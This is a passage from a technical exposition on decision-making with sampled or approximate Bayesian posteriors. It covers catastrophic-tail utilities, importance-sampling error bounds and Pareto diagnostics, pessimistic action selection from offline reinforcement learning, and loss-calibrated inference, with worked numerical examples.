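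Every sample average is still finite. Let α = 2, and let ln c be 0.1 times a Student-t variable with ten degrees of freedom. The average of −1/c settles near −1.006 and stays there for as many draws as a computer could produce. If we leave out the worst scenarios, with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the expectation is also −1.006. But if the omitted scenarios have a total probability of only 5 × 10⁻²⁴, the expectation is about −2, and it falls without limit as the omitted probability goes to zero. The change comes from scenarios where consumption is around 10⁻²⁴ of its normal level.

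Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that such tails matter for policy. Weitzman sets a floor under consumption and derives its level from what society would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as the end of civilization. With α = 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption if the catastrophe is valued at 100 times annual consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is valued at 1,000 times. Expected marginal utility determines how much present consumption people would give up for one more certain unit in the future. By Weitzman's "dismal theorem", it goes to infinity as the floor approaches zero, no matter how many observations there are.

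Weitzman attributes the result to "pointwise but nonuniform convergence". For any one floor, enough data bring the expectation to its correct value, but no amount of data does so for all floors at once. Weitzman concludes that a simulation has to go very deep into the bad tail to be credible. He also argues that replacing infinity with a bound does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on the bound.

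Expected marginal utility depends more strongly on the floor for consumption, c, when the tail is heavier. With α = 2, marginal utility is 1/c². Suppose ln c is 0.2 times a Student-t variable with three degrees of freedom. If the floor is 0.01, scenarios at the floor have a probability of 0.00009 and contribute 0.9 to expected marginal utility. If it is 0.001, their probability is 0.00003 but they contribute 27, and about a quarter of runs with 50,000 draws contain no such scenario. In the example with ten degrees of freedom, the contribution is below 10⁻⁸ for either floor. Weitzman's concern therefore applies mainly when there are few data and the outcomes are widely spread.

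The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and gave a simpler model in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If the density of c behaves like c^k near zero, expected utility is finite when α < k + 2 and expected marginal utility is finite when α < k + 1, so heavy tails alone are not enough for the theorem. To estimate the tail, Nordhaus examined ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found an exponent of about 3 and concluded that infinite expected marginal utility would require α to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

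This margin is smaller than Nordhaus suggests. His estimates are exponents of the cumulative distribution, which are one higher than k, so the threshold equals the exponent. It is 3 for an exponent of 3, and 2.36 for his estimate for declines of more than 70%. Weitzman uses α = 2. The estimate for the largest declines is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.75, which Nordhaus says is too small because the ten-year periods overlap.

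Nordhaus's other objection, which is more important for choosing between actions, is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. A comparison can be finite even if the expected utility of each policy is not. For example, if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on which policy to choose. In a simulation, such shared losses cancel if both actions are evaluated on the same draws. But the losses don't cancel if one of the actions causes or prevents the catastrophe.

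In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) consider it invalid to combine this utility function with heavy tails, because the axioms that justify maximizing expected utility do not cover infinite expected utility. They also think that experts can learn enough about the uncertain quantities to agree on them, and report that the policies from their own climate model changed little under reasonable changes to its inputs. Ñíguez and colleagues instead keep the utility function and replace the Student-t distribution with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial. Expected utility then always exists, but only because this density has thin tails by construction. They note, when describing Geweke's work, that data often cannot distinguish between the competing distributions.

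### Limiting losses outside the sample

Ikefuji and colleagues prove that expected utility is finite for every possible distribution only if the utility function is bounded. There is a reasonable case for a bound, since the usual unbounded function, as Nordhaus points out, implies paying $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its probability of hitting the Earth is 10^(−1,000,000). But the level of the bound is a value judgement, and a user who lowers it only to make the computation easier may change which action is best. A bound also does not guarantee a good choice. The funds that can lose 20,000 have bounded utilities, and an investor who uses 50,000 draws still buys one.

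With a known bound on losses, the user can allow for the worst case outside the sample. Reversing the formula for the number of draws shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of N actions has at most a probability of

ln(N/δ)/n

of a result worse than its worst sampled result. For 1,000 funds and 50,000 draws, this probability is 0.0002. A fund without a sampled collapse could therefore have an expected loss of up to 0.0002 × 20,000, or about 4, and its value could be as low as −3. An investor who uses this figure keeps cash, which is correct.

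However, the investor also rejects funds that are safe. If a fund could conceivably lose 20,000, its worst-case value does not exceed that of cash until 198,000 draws have passed without a collapse. The bound also requires independent draws, so it gives no guarantee about a mode that a Markov chain has never visited.

Rare-event simulation estimates a small probability with far fewer draws, but for one action at a time. The investor defines a series of levels that lead towards a fund's collapse, such as increasing debts of its issuer, so that about a tenth of the scenarios at each level reach the next. The simulation keeps the scenarios that reach a level, generates new ones from the posterior restricted to that level, and repeats this until it reaches the collapse. The estimate is the product of the fractions. (Importance sampling can also direct draws towards the collapse, by means of weights.)

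A collapse with probability one in 10,000 requires four levels. If the draws at each level are independent, about 14,400 draws in total give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million for plain sampling. For a probability of one in a million, the totals are 32,400 and 100 million. In practice the draws within a level usually come from a Markov chain, so the totals for the multilevel method are too low.

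Checking only the fund with the highest estimate is not enough. If it fails, the investor moves on to the next one, whose estimate is probably also high because the draws contain too few collapses. With 50,000 draws, about 125 of the 1,000 funds look better than cash. Checking them all takes 1.8 million draws, more than the 792,000 that plain sampling would need to reject every fund. If collapses are rarer, with probability one in a million, about 950 funds look better than cash, and checking them takes 31 million draws, fewer than the 79 million for plain sampling.

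The investor also has to know roughly how a collapse would happen. Levels based on an issuer's debts will not lead the simulation to a collapse caused by fraud.

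## Importance sampling and the weight of rarely drawn regions

Importance sampling can correct the errors of a variational approximation without a Markov chain, by reweighting draws from the approximation. This works well if the approximation is close to the posterior. Otherwise a few draws determine most of the estimate, and an optimizer can exploit them.

### Weighting the draws

The distribution q that the user draws from is called the proposal. Each of the n draws gets a weight:

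wᵢ = p(D | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ)

The weight equals the ratio of the posterior density to the proposal density, r(θ) = p(θ | D)/q(θ), times the unknown constant p(D). Dividing the weights by their sum removes the constant, and the estimate is a weighted average:

Wᵢ = wᵢ / Σ wⱼ and Û(a) = Σ Wᵢ u(a, θᵢ)

In the power plant example, the probability of overheating was 3% under the posterior and 0.5% under the approximation. If both distributions have the same shape on each side of the critical temperature, r is 6 for hot draws and 0.975 for cool ones. Of 10,000 draws, about 50 are hot, and together they get about 3% of the weight. The estimate for running the plant is then 0.97 with a standard error of 0.004, so the operator correctly shuts it down. But if the approximation had left out the hot region, there would be no hot draws to weight.

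A worse proposal makes the weights very unequal. Suppose the posterior is normal with mean 3 and variance 1, and the proposal is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then r(θ) = exp(3θ − 4.5). The largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.8, and it gets about 12% of the total weight. The heaviest 100 draws together get about 70%.

### A bound for each function separately

Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, bound the error in terms of ρ, the average of r² under the proposal. Their Theorem 2.1 covers all functions with values between −1 and 1:

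max over u of E[ (Û − U)² ] ≤ 4ρ/n

They also show that the bias is at most 12ρ/n. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the errors are half as large, so the root-mean-square error is at most √(ρ/n). With 10,000 draws, this bound on the root-mean-square error is 0.011 in the power plant example, where ρ is 1.13. For the two normal distributions, ρ is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the same number of draws gives a bound of 0.9, which is nearly useless.

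As in Rudolf's theorem for Markov chains, the maximum over functions is outside the expectation over the draws, so the theorem gives every function the same pointwise bound but does not cover a function chosen after the draws are known. If the maximum were inside, the left-hand side would be 4 for any continuous posterior and any n, because the total variation distance between the draws and such a posterior is always 1. In *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022) define a failure probability for importance sampling that is also pointwise, because the maximum over functions is outside the probability.

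Agapiou and colleagues call the square root of the left-hand side of their bound a distance between random measures, and note that it reduces to total variation distance when the measures are not random. They contrast their theorem with an earlier one for restricted classes of functions. The constants in the earlier theorem depend on covering numbers and are often intractable.

For a uniform guarantee over N actions, Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound give n = Nρ/(δε²), which is linear in N, as for heavy-tailed utilities. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of N if r never exceeds a known bound B. The estimate is more than ε too high only if the sum of r(θᵢ)(u(a, θᵢ) − U(a) − ε) is positive. Each term averages −ε and has a range of at most B, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and

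n = B² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With B = 6, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a million actions require 3.2 million draws, compared with 225 billion under Chebyshev's inequality. However, B depends on the constant p(D), which the user usually doesn't know.

### About exp(KL) draws

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, argue that ρ often greatly overstates the number of draws needed. Their theorems use L = KL(p‖q), the average of ln r under the posterior. (Variational inference usually minimizes the divergence in the other direction.) If ln r stays close to L over most of the posterior, then about e^L draws are both necessary and sufficient. With e^(L+t) draws, the mean absolute error of the estimate that uses the exact ratios r is at most

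e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(ln r > L + t/2)

times the root-mean-square utility, where P is the posterior probability. With e^(L−t) draws, the weighted average can fail completely. Consider an action with utility 1 where ln r is at most L − t/2 and 0 elsewhere. Its expected utility may be close to 0, but its estimate is exactly 1 with probability at least 1 − e^(−t/2). This is because the proposal produces a ratio above y with probability at most 1/y, so the draws will probably include none of the points where the utility is 0.

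For the two normal distributions, L is 4.5, so e^L is about 90. The standard deviation of ln r under the posterior is 3, a large fraction of L, so 90 draws is not a sharp threshold. With 90 draws, half of the posterior still lies where r exceeds the number of draws, and the expected number of proposal draws in any such region is less than one.

The table repeats the example in more dimensions, with a distance of 3 in every coordinate. The last column gives the posterior probability of the region where r exceeds 10,000. In each row, 10,000 draws miss this region completely in more than 90% of runs.

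| Dimensions | e^L | ρ | Part of the posterior usually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8,100 | 6% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 6.6 × 10⁷ | 48% |
| 3 | 730,000 | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 80% |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 98% |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁹ | 99.99% |

In d dimensions, L is 4.5d and the standard deviation of ln r is 3√d, so on a logarithmic scale the threshold becomes sharper relative to L as d grows. Agapiou and colleagues stress that dimension alone is not the cause. If the two distributions differed in only one of ten coordinates, e^L and ρ would still be 90 and 8,100.

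The theorem does not accurately predict the exact number of draws needed. In one dimension, its error bound reaches 0.1 after about 3 billion draws, whereas the bound with ρ reaches it after only 810,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimize their bounds, and Cérou and colleagues warn that these bounds are quite inaccurate for practical use.

Cérou and colleagues also describe a type of problem where ρ is too pessimistic. For example, let r be 1,000,000 on a region with 1% of the posterior probability, 100 on a region with the other 99%, and 0 elsewhere. Then ρ is about 10,000 and e^L is about 110. The 1% region contributes almost all of ρ, but missing it changes the expectation of a utility between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. However, e^L, like the divergence in variational inference, doesn't account for the size of the losses. If an action loses 20,000 in the 1% region, missing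 that region leaves out an expected loss of 200.

### Two test functions

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves a lower limit on the number of draws needed, without assuming that ln r is concentrated. The theorem covers estimates that weight each draw by r without dividing by the sum of the weights, and it considers two functions, the constant 1 and ln r. If the estimate of the constant is at most 1 + ε, then no ratio in the sample exceeds n(1 + ε), so the estimate of the average of ln r is at most (1 + ε) ln(n(1 + ε)). If the true average, L, exceeds this upper limit by more than δ, then in every run the estimate for the constant is off by more than ε, the estimate for ln r is off by more than δ, or both.

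For the two normal distributions with ε = δ = 0.1, this happens whenever n is below 50. Since ln r = 3θ − 4.5, the second function is equivalent to an ordinary payoff that increases linearly with θ. The limit is only a necessary condition, and 50 draws would be far too few for most decisions.

A second version of the theorem replaces ln r with r itself and gives a limit based on ρ. Sanz-Alonso estimated the quantities for this version from 100 million draws and reported that about 1,000 draws are necessary at a distance of 3 and about 10,000 at a distance of 3.5. The exact formula gives 6,700 and 170,000. The simulated figures are too low, probably because most of ρ comes from values of θ near 6 and 7 respectively, and even 100 million standard normal draws contain almost none that large. Importance sampling is difficult for the same reason, since its draws can miss regions that carry much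 of the weight.

### Proposals for rare events

When a small probability matters, its relative error is more important than its absolute error. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence in this case is KL(p_A‖q), where p_A is the posterior restricted to the event A and q is the proposal. If the proposal is the posterior itself, the exponential of this divergence is 1/P(A), which agrees with the counting argument for missed events.

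Their theorem leaves a gap around the threshold, as wide as the fluctuations of the log ratio. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close it. They consider a sequence of problems in which the event may become rarer and the dimension may grow. The estimated probability divided by the true one converges to 1 if and only if

p_A(θ) / (n q(θ)) → 0 in probability, for θ drawn from p_A

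The number of draws must therefore grow faster than the density ratio at almost every point where the event typically occurs. Having many draws land in the event is necessary but not sufficient, because they may all land in an atypical part of it.

A well-chosen proposal can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose θ has a standard normal posterior and the plant fails when θ exceeds 4, which has probability about 1 in 32,000. Plain sampling needs many times 32,000 draws to estimate this probability accurately. The best normal proposal has mean 4.23 and standard deviation 0.22, and its e^KL is only 1.5. Beh and colleagues prove that as such a threshold rises, this kind of proposal gives accurate estimates as long as n goes to infinity, however slowly.

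However, this proposal has much thinner tails than the posterior, so the weighted estimate has infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for both methods to work.

The proposal also suits only one event, so a user with many actions needs a proposal that covers the losses of all of them. In the example with 1,000 funds, each issuer collapsed with probability 1/10,000. If the investor can simulate the collapses, they can take half of the draws from the posterior and half from scenarios in which a randomly chosen issuer collapses. Each collapse is then six times as likely to appear in a draw, so the investor needs about 16,500 draws instead of 99,000 to include every collapse with 95% probability. Since half of the draws come from the posterior, r never exceeds 2.

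Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, study a similar mixture for cross-validation, which leaves out each observation in turn and predicts it from the others. Each observation therefore requires a different posterior. A mixture of all these posteriors can serve as the proposal, but if the posteriors differ greatly, the mixture may have several modes and be hard to sample.

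### What an optimizer can exploit

With the two normal distributions and 10,000 draws, an optimizer can go wrong in two ways. First, it can miss losses in regions that the proposal rarely draws. Suppose an action has utility 1 unless θ exceeds 4.57, and 0 above that, so that its true expected utility is 0.94. The proposal puts only 0.0002% of its probability above 4.57, so in 98% of runs there is no draw there and the estimate is 1. In those runs the optimizer chooses this action over a safe one with utility 0.97. If the draws came from the posterior instead, about 580 of the 10,000 would lie above 4.57.

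The second involves gains on a heavily weighted draw. Suppose an investor can keep cash, with utility 0, or pay 1 for a bet that returns 100 if θ falls in a chosen interval of width 0.01. No such interval has a posterior probability above 0.4%, so every bet has an expected utility of −0.6 or less. But the interval that contains the heaviest draw has an estimated probability of about 12%, so the bet on it appears to be worth 11. The investor buys that bet and loses 0.7 on average. With 10,000 draws from the posterior, the investor would almost certainly keep cash, because a bet would look profitable only if more than 100 draws fell in its interval, and at most 40 are expected to.

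An investor who chose one interval in advance would probably have avoided the second error, because the heaviest draw rarely falls in a given interval. The first error occurs even for a single action chosen in advance.

### Checking the weights

The usual measure of the weights' quality is the effective sample size, 1/Σ Wᵢ². For large n it is approximately n/ρ, which is 1.2 for the two normal distributions with 10,000 draws. In a typical run, however, it is about 40, because the draws contain none of the extreme ratios that dominate ρ. It also does not depend on the utility, so it is the same for every action.

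Chatterjee and Diaconis criticize variance estimates for a similar reason. They prove that for any tolerance there is a fixed number of draws at which the estimated variance is probably below that tolerance, however bad the proposal is. Their bound on this number is about 10³⁰³ at a tolerance of 0.1, so the objection is theoretical. They suggest instead checking the heaviest draw's average share of the total weight, and accepting the sample if this is below, say, 1%. The 12% in the example would fail this test.

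Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights. They use the largest 20% of the weights or the largest 3√n, whichever is fewer, so 300 weights for n = 10,000 draws. They then replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. This reduces the influence of chance on the largest weights but adds some bias.

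The fitted shape parameter k̂ describes how heavy the tail is. For a positive shape k, moments of order below 1/k exist, so the variance is finite if k is below 0.5 and the mean is finite if k is below 1. For example, if the posterior is exponential with rate 1 and the proposal is exponential with rate 3, then r is e^(2θ)/3 and exceeds y with probability proportional to y^(−3/2), so k is 2/3.

For k between 0.5 and 1, the error of plain importance sampling shrinks only like n^(k−1). At k = 0.7, one more digit of accuracy takes about 2,000 times as many draws, and at k = 0.9 it takes 10 billion times as many. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend a limit on k̂, the estimate of k, of 0.7 for samples of more than about 2,000 draws and 1 − 1/log₁₀ n for smaller ones. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) applies this rule to approximate posteriors from a neural network. If k̂ is at most 0.7,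 the user accepts the weighted draws, and otherwise switches to a slower method.

A high k̂ can be a correct warning even when the variance is finite. For the two normal distributions, all moments of r exist, so the true k is 0. But over the range of the 300 largest weights, the tail resembles a power law with k near 1. Vehtari and colleagues interpret k̂ as describing the sample as well as the limit for infinitely many draws.

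### One k̂ for each utility

Checking the tail of the weights is not enough if utilities are unbounded. Suppose the posterior is exponential with rate 1 and the proposal is exponential with rate 1.5. The weights have k = 0.33, which is safe. But if an action has a loss of e^(0.6θ), the product of weight and loss grows like e^(1.1θ) and has k = 0.73, although the expected loss is only 2.5. The user should therefore estimate k from the products of weight and utility for each action. *Pareto diagnostics*, a guide for users of the statistical software Stan, notes that k̂ works for any expectation estimated from a finite sample, so the user can also apply it to unweighted posterior draws.

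In an early version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) multiply the weight by √(1 + u²) instead of u when the utility u can be zero. If u lies between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 1 and 1.41, so k̂ is nearly the same for all actions. It can still help assess the proposal, but it hardly helps distinguish well-estimated actions from badly estimated ones.

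More seriously, k̂ contains no information about regions without draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a proposal that is uniform over many points, and a target that puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. With a million points and 10,000 draws, 99% of runs miss the important point. Those runs miss about half of the posterior, but none of the checks detect this. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000, the heaviest draw has 0.01% of the total weight, and there is no tail to fit.

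Screening actions by k̂ can make the selection worse. An investor who rejects every fund with a high k̂ will tend to reject funds whose collapses appear among the draws and keep funds whose collapses were never drawn.

Two experimental studies support using k̂ to check estimates of expectations fixed in advance, but neither tested the highest of many estimates. Vehtari and colleagues found in extensive experiments that estimates were reliable when k̂ was below 0.7. Vehtari and Bockting ran 100 repetitions of each of 37 combinations of models and data sets, and concluded that Pareto smoothing can be trusted only if every k̂ is below 0.7. They add that errors for different held-out observations are correlated when their estimates use the same draws, so checking each one separately does not give the error of their total. They propose estimating the error of the total directly, but warn that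 this estimate can fail for the same reasons as the result it is meant to check.

*To MCMC or not to MCMC* points out that the unweighted approximation can be adequate for the decision even when k̂ is high. Suppose the two normal distributions have a second coordinate on which they agree, and an action's utility depends only on that coordinate and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The plain average of the utility over 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.005. Weighting the draws reduces the effective sample size to about 40 and raises the standard error to 0.08.

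Some algorithms shift and rescale the draws from a bad proposal to bring k̂ below 0.7. Vehtari and Bockting cite a 2026 study by Riha and colleagues in which this lowered k̂ but did not always improve the estimate, possibly because the algorithm reused the same draws. They recommend using the procedure as a check, not to compute the estimate.

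## When a good decision needs less than uniform accuracy

A uniform error of at most ε limits the regret to 2ε, but this condition is stricter than necessary because the regret depends only on the errors for the best action and the chosen one. The other estimates can be badly wrong without increasing the regret, provided that they don't cause a poor action to be chosen.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, relax the requirement on the best action as well. For any estimates whatsoever, they prove that

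U(a\*) − U(â) ≤ min { [U(a\*) − U(b)] + [U(b) − Û(b)] } + max [Û(a) − U(a)]

where the minimum is over all actions b and the maximum over all actions a. Suppose the estimate for the best action is 0.4 too low, but another action is worth only 0.01 less and has a correct estimate. If no action is overvalued by more than 0.02, the regret is at most 0.03. One good action with a decent estimate is therefore enough to keep the minimum small, whereas a single large overestimate anywhere makes the maximum large.

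### Differences and gaps

Even a large overestimate matters only if it changes the winner. An action a gets an estimate at least as high as a\* only if

[Û(a) − U(a)] − [Û(a\*) − U(a\*)] ≥ U(a\*) − U(a)

The left-hand side is the difference between two errors, so any error that is the same for both actions cancels. The right-hand side is the gap in true value. If the best action is worth 0.9 and is estimated correctly, the estimate for an action worth 0.2 can be almost 0.7 too high without changing the choice between them.

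Using the same draws for all actions often makes errors cancel. Shapiro gives the variance of the estimated difference between two actions evaluated on the same n independent draws:

Var(Û(a) − Û(b)) = [ Var u(a, θ) + Var u(b, θ) − 2 Cov(u(a, θ), u(b, θ)) ] / n

With separate draws for each action, the covariance term disappears. Suppose two portfolios have utilities with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.99. With 10,000 shared draws, the standard error is 0.005 for each estimate but only 0.0007 for their difference. If one portfolio is better by 0.002, the investor ranks them correctly in 99.8% of runs, compared with 61% using 10,000 separate draws for each portfolio. Shared draws do worse than separate draws if the utilities are negatively correlated. For bets on heads and tails of the same coin, they double the variance of the difference.

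A large gap between the best action and the rest also reduces the number of draws needed. If the best of N actions is better than every other by at least g, then g can replace the permitted regret in Shapiro's formula for sample average approximation. For example, if there are a million actions, g is 0.05 and utility differences have a standard deviation of at most 0.2, about 810 draws are enough to find the best action with 95% probability. Estimating all million values to within g/2 would take 14,000 draws by the union bound.

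Actions far below the best add little to the number of draws needed. With a million actions, about 1,600 draws are enough if nine are 0.02 below the best and the rest are at least 0.2 below it, whereas the formula would require 5,000 if all the others were 0.02 below. These gaps explain why a small sample often works, but the user rarely knows them beforehand and so can seldom use them to justify choosing one.

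When actions form a continuum, no gap in expected utility separates the best action from the others, but expected utility can still have a sharp peak. Shapiro considers problems in which the utility is concave and piecewise linear in the action, θ has finitely many possible values and one action is best. An example is the problem of the investor with a fixed penalty rate below a target and a fixed reward rate above it. In such problems, the probability that the optimizer finds exactly the best action approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of draws grows. The number of draws needed is roughly proportional to a condition number, which is the variance of the utility's slope divided by the square of its mean, in the worst direction away from the best action. If the mean slope in that direction is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, the condition number is 100, and about 970 draws reduce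 the probability of missing the best action to 0.1%.

### Pessimistic choice

A quantilizer limits the harm from overestimates by choosing at random among the top actions. A pessimistic rule instead subtracts an error allowance w(a) from each estimate and picks the action ã with the highest value of Û(a) − w(a). If every error is within its allowance, then

U(ã) ≥ Û(ã) − w(ã) ≥ Û(a\*) − w(a\*) ≥ U(a\*) − 2w(a\*)

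The regret is at most twice the allowance for the best action, however uncertain the other estimates are. The first step requires the lower bounds Û(a) − w(a) to hold for all actions at once, because ã depends on the draws. The middle step holds because ã maximizes this lower bound, and the last step needs only a pointwise guarantee for a\*.

For example, suppose one action is worth 0.60 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.01. A thousand others are worth 0.50 and their estimates have standard errors of 0.1, with all errors independent and normal. The highest estimate among the thousand averages 0.82, so an ordinary optimizer nearly always picks a worse action. An allowance of 3.9 standard errors gives lower bounds that all hold together with 95% probability, and the pessimistic rule then picks the best action in more than 99% of runs. If one of the noisy actions is instead worth 0.80,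 the rule still picks the one worth 0.60 in about 93% of runs, with a regret of 0.20. Pessimism helps most when the best action is also easy to evaluate, and it does not change the choice when all allowances are equal.

Buckman and colleagues also analyze partial pessimism, which subtracts only a fraction α of the allowance. For a single decision, their bound on the regret becomes

(1 + α) · w(a\*) + (1 − α) · max w(a)

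In the example where the precise action is best, the bound is 0.43 for α = 0, 0.25 for α = 0.5 and 0.08 for α = 1. The bound is always lowest for full pessimism (α = 1), although Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between the extremes. Their claim can still be true of typical performance, since the bound applies to the worst case.

Much of this theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, from recorded data. In an example with A actions, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) includes the factor √(ln(2A/ξ)) in the allowances so that they all hold at once, where ξ is the permitted failure probability. A uniform guarantee has the same logarithmic factor, but here the factor affects the bound on the decision's loss only through the allowance for the best action.

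For decisions with many steps, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound that includes twice the sum of the allowances along the best policy's path. The theorem assumes that the allowances hold for every situation and action. In practice, the method estimates them from the disagreement among models in a bootstrapped ensemble. An investor who resampled their draws in this way would give an allowance of zero to a fund whose collapse is missing from the draws.

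### Concave utilities without covering numbers

In some problems the expected regret is small even though no uniform guarantee is possible. Suppose θ consists of d unknown numbers, an action a is a guess at all of them, and the utility is minus half the squared distance between a and θ. The error Û(a) − U(a) changes linearly with a, so it is unbounded over all possible guesses. The best action is the posterior mean, and sample average approximation gives the mean of the n draws. Its expected regret is V/(2n), where V is the sum of the posterior variances. With V = 1, 50 draws give an expected regret of 0.01 for any d.

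Liu and Tong prove similar results for a wide class of problems. The set of allowed actions must be convex, the draws independent, and the utility concave in the action for almost every θ. The gradient of the utility with respect to the action must have a variance of at most σ². The expected utility must be the sum of a part whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L and a part whose slope is at most M. If the utility also has a curvature of at least μ everywhere, the expected regret is at most ε when

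n ≥ C · max{ L/μ, (σ² + M²)/(με) }

for some universal constant C. Without the curvature condition, the user adds to the sample problem a small penalty for moving away from an initial guess. The number of draws then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and in proportion to the squared distance from the guess to the best action. Neither formula contains the covering-number term of Shapiro's bound for continuous actions.

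The proof replaces one of the n draws with a fresh one. Because of the curvature, this moves the sample solution only by a distance of order 1/n on average. The solution therefore performs almost as well on a fresh draw as on a draw the optimizer used, so the estimate for the chosen action cannot be much too high on average. The proof doesn't require accurate estimates for the actions the optimizer rejects.

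The constants can still depend on the number of dimensions. If each of the d unknowns in the guessing example has variance 1, then V = d and the user needs 50d draws. Liu and Tong acknowledge that σ and M may grow with d, and that, given earlier lower bounds, some dependence on dimension is unavoidable in general. Guaranteeing a small regret with probability 1 − δ, rather than on average, also multiplies the accuracy term by 1/δ under these conditions. Liu and Tong obtain a logarithmic dependence on δ by assuming lighter tails.

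### Spending draws on the contenders

When the user can evaluate actions separately, they can stop evaluating those whose estimates are well below the highest. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all but ten of a million actions are more than 0.2 worse than the best. The user first evaluates every action on 3,640 draws, which gives a uniform accuracy of 0.05 with 97.5% probability, and discards those whose estimates are more than 0.1 below the highest. This keeps the best action and at most nine others. Another 33,400 draws estimate the remaining actions to within 0.01, also with 97.5% probability, so the regret is at most 0.02. The total is about 3.6 billion evaluations of the utility function, compared with 87.5 billion for evaluating every action on the 87,500 draws required by the union bound.

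The median elimination algorithm does not need large gaps. In each round, it evaluates the remaining actions on new draws and discards the half with the lowest estimates. If each round uses 2 ln(3/δ)/ε² draws, then by Hoeffding's inequality any given action's estimate is more than ε/2 too low with probability at most δ/3, and the same bound holds for its being more than ε/2 too high. So with probability at least 1 − δ/3, the estimate for the best remaining action is at most ε/2 too low. In that case, an action that is more than ε worse can beat it only if its own estimate is more than ε/2 too high. On average, at most a fraction δ/3 of the actions have estimates that far too high, so the probability that at least half of them do is at most 2δ/3. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, some action within ε of the best remaining action survives the round.

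This argument uses only pointwise guarantees and an average, so the total number of evaluations is proportional to N, with no ln N factor. The user divides the permitted regret and failure probability among the rounds. In practice, however, the constants are so large that this method needs more evaluations than the union bound. For a million actions, a regret of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the usual division among rounds requires about 5.8 million evaluations per original action, 66 times as many as the union bound. Using confidence intervals to discard actions, as in the two-stage example, is more useful when the gaps between actions are large.

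### Fitting the approximation to the decision

Variational inference can also concentrate on what matters for the decision. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues do this by making the utility part of the objective. For positive utilities, Jensen's inequality gives

ln U(a) ≥ ∫ q(θ) ln[ p(θ | D) u(a, θ) / q(θ) ] dθ

The algorithm raises the right-hand side by changing q and a in turn. For a fixed action, the best q is the closest in KL divergence to the posterior reweighted by that action's utility. For a fixed q, the algorithm picks the action with the highest average of ln u.

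This procedure can get stuck at the wrong action. In the power plant example, the exact probability of overheating is 3%, and adding 0.01 to every utility makes them all positive. If the algorithm starts with running the plant, the reweighted posterior gives overheating a probability of 0.03%, because running the plant has almost no utility if it overheats. The algorithm therefore keeps the plant running, even if q can have any shape. If it starts with shutting down, the reweighting has no effect and it correctly stays with that action. Adding 10 instead of 0.01 would let it switch from running to shutting down, but the method approaches ordinary variational inference as the constant grows.

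Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found small gains from fitting the approximation to the utility. They classified points in 100 synthetic data sets and measured regret on a scale from 0 for the best decisions to 1 for the worst. In one setting, where the loss from a false alarm was about a fifth of the loss from a missed case, fitting to the utility reduced the regret of a simple normal approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, which approximates each observation's contribution by a simple factor and refines the factors one by one, had a regret of 0.0011 without using the utility.

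Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, combine the two ideas by adding one more factor for the utility. In their version of the power plant example, this method led to shutting the plant down, while ordinary expectation propagation and both kinds of variational inference led to leaving it running. But in a larger test on simulated classification problems, they found no significant difference between the versions with and without the utility. Switching from variational inference to expectation propagation mattered far more, reducing the regret from 0.054 to 0.00007 in one typical setting. A better general-purpose approximation is therefore worth trying first.

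Another option is to keep the approximation and correct the decisions. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, train a small neural network that takes 20 quantiles of the approximate predictions and returns a decision. The network learns from observed outcomes, with a penalty for departing from the decision that the approximation recommends. On data about music listening, it reduced the average loss by 7–24% when overestimates and underestimates were penalized at different rates or in proportion to their size, but it did not reduce the squared-error loss. In another experiment, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, and the network recovered nearly optimal decisions in all three.

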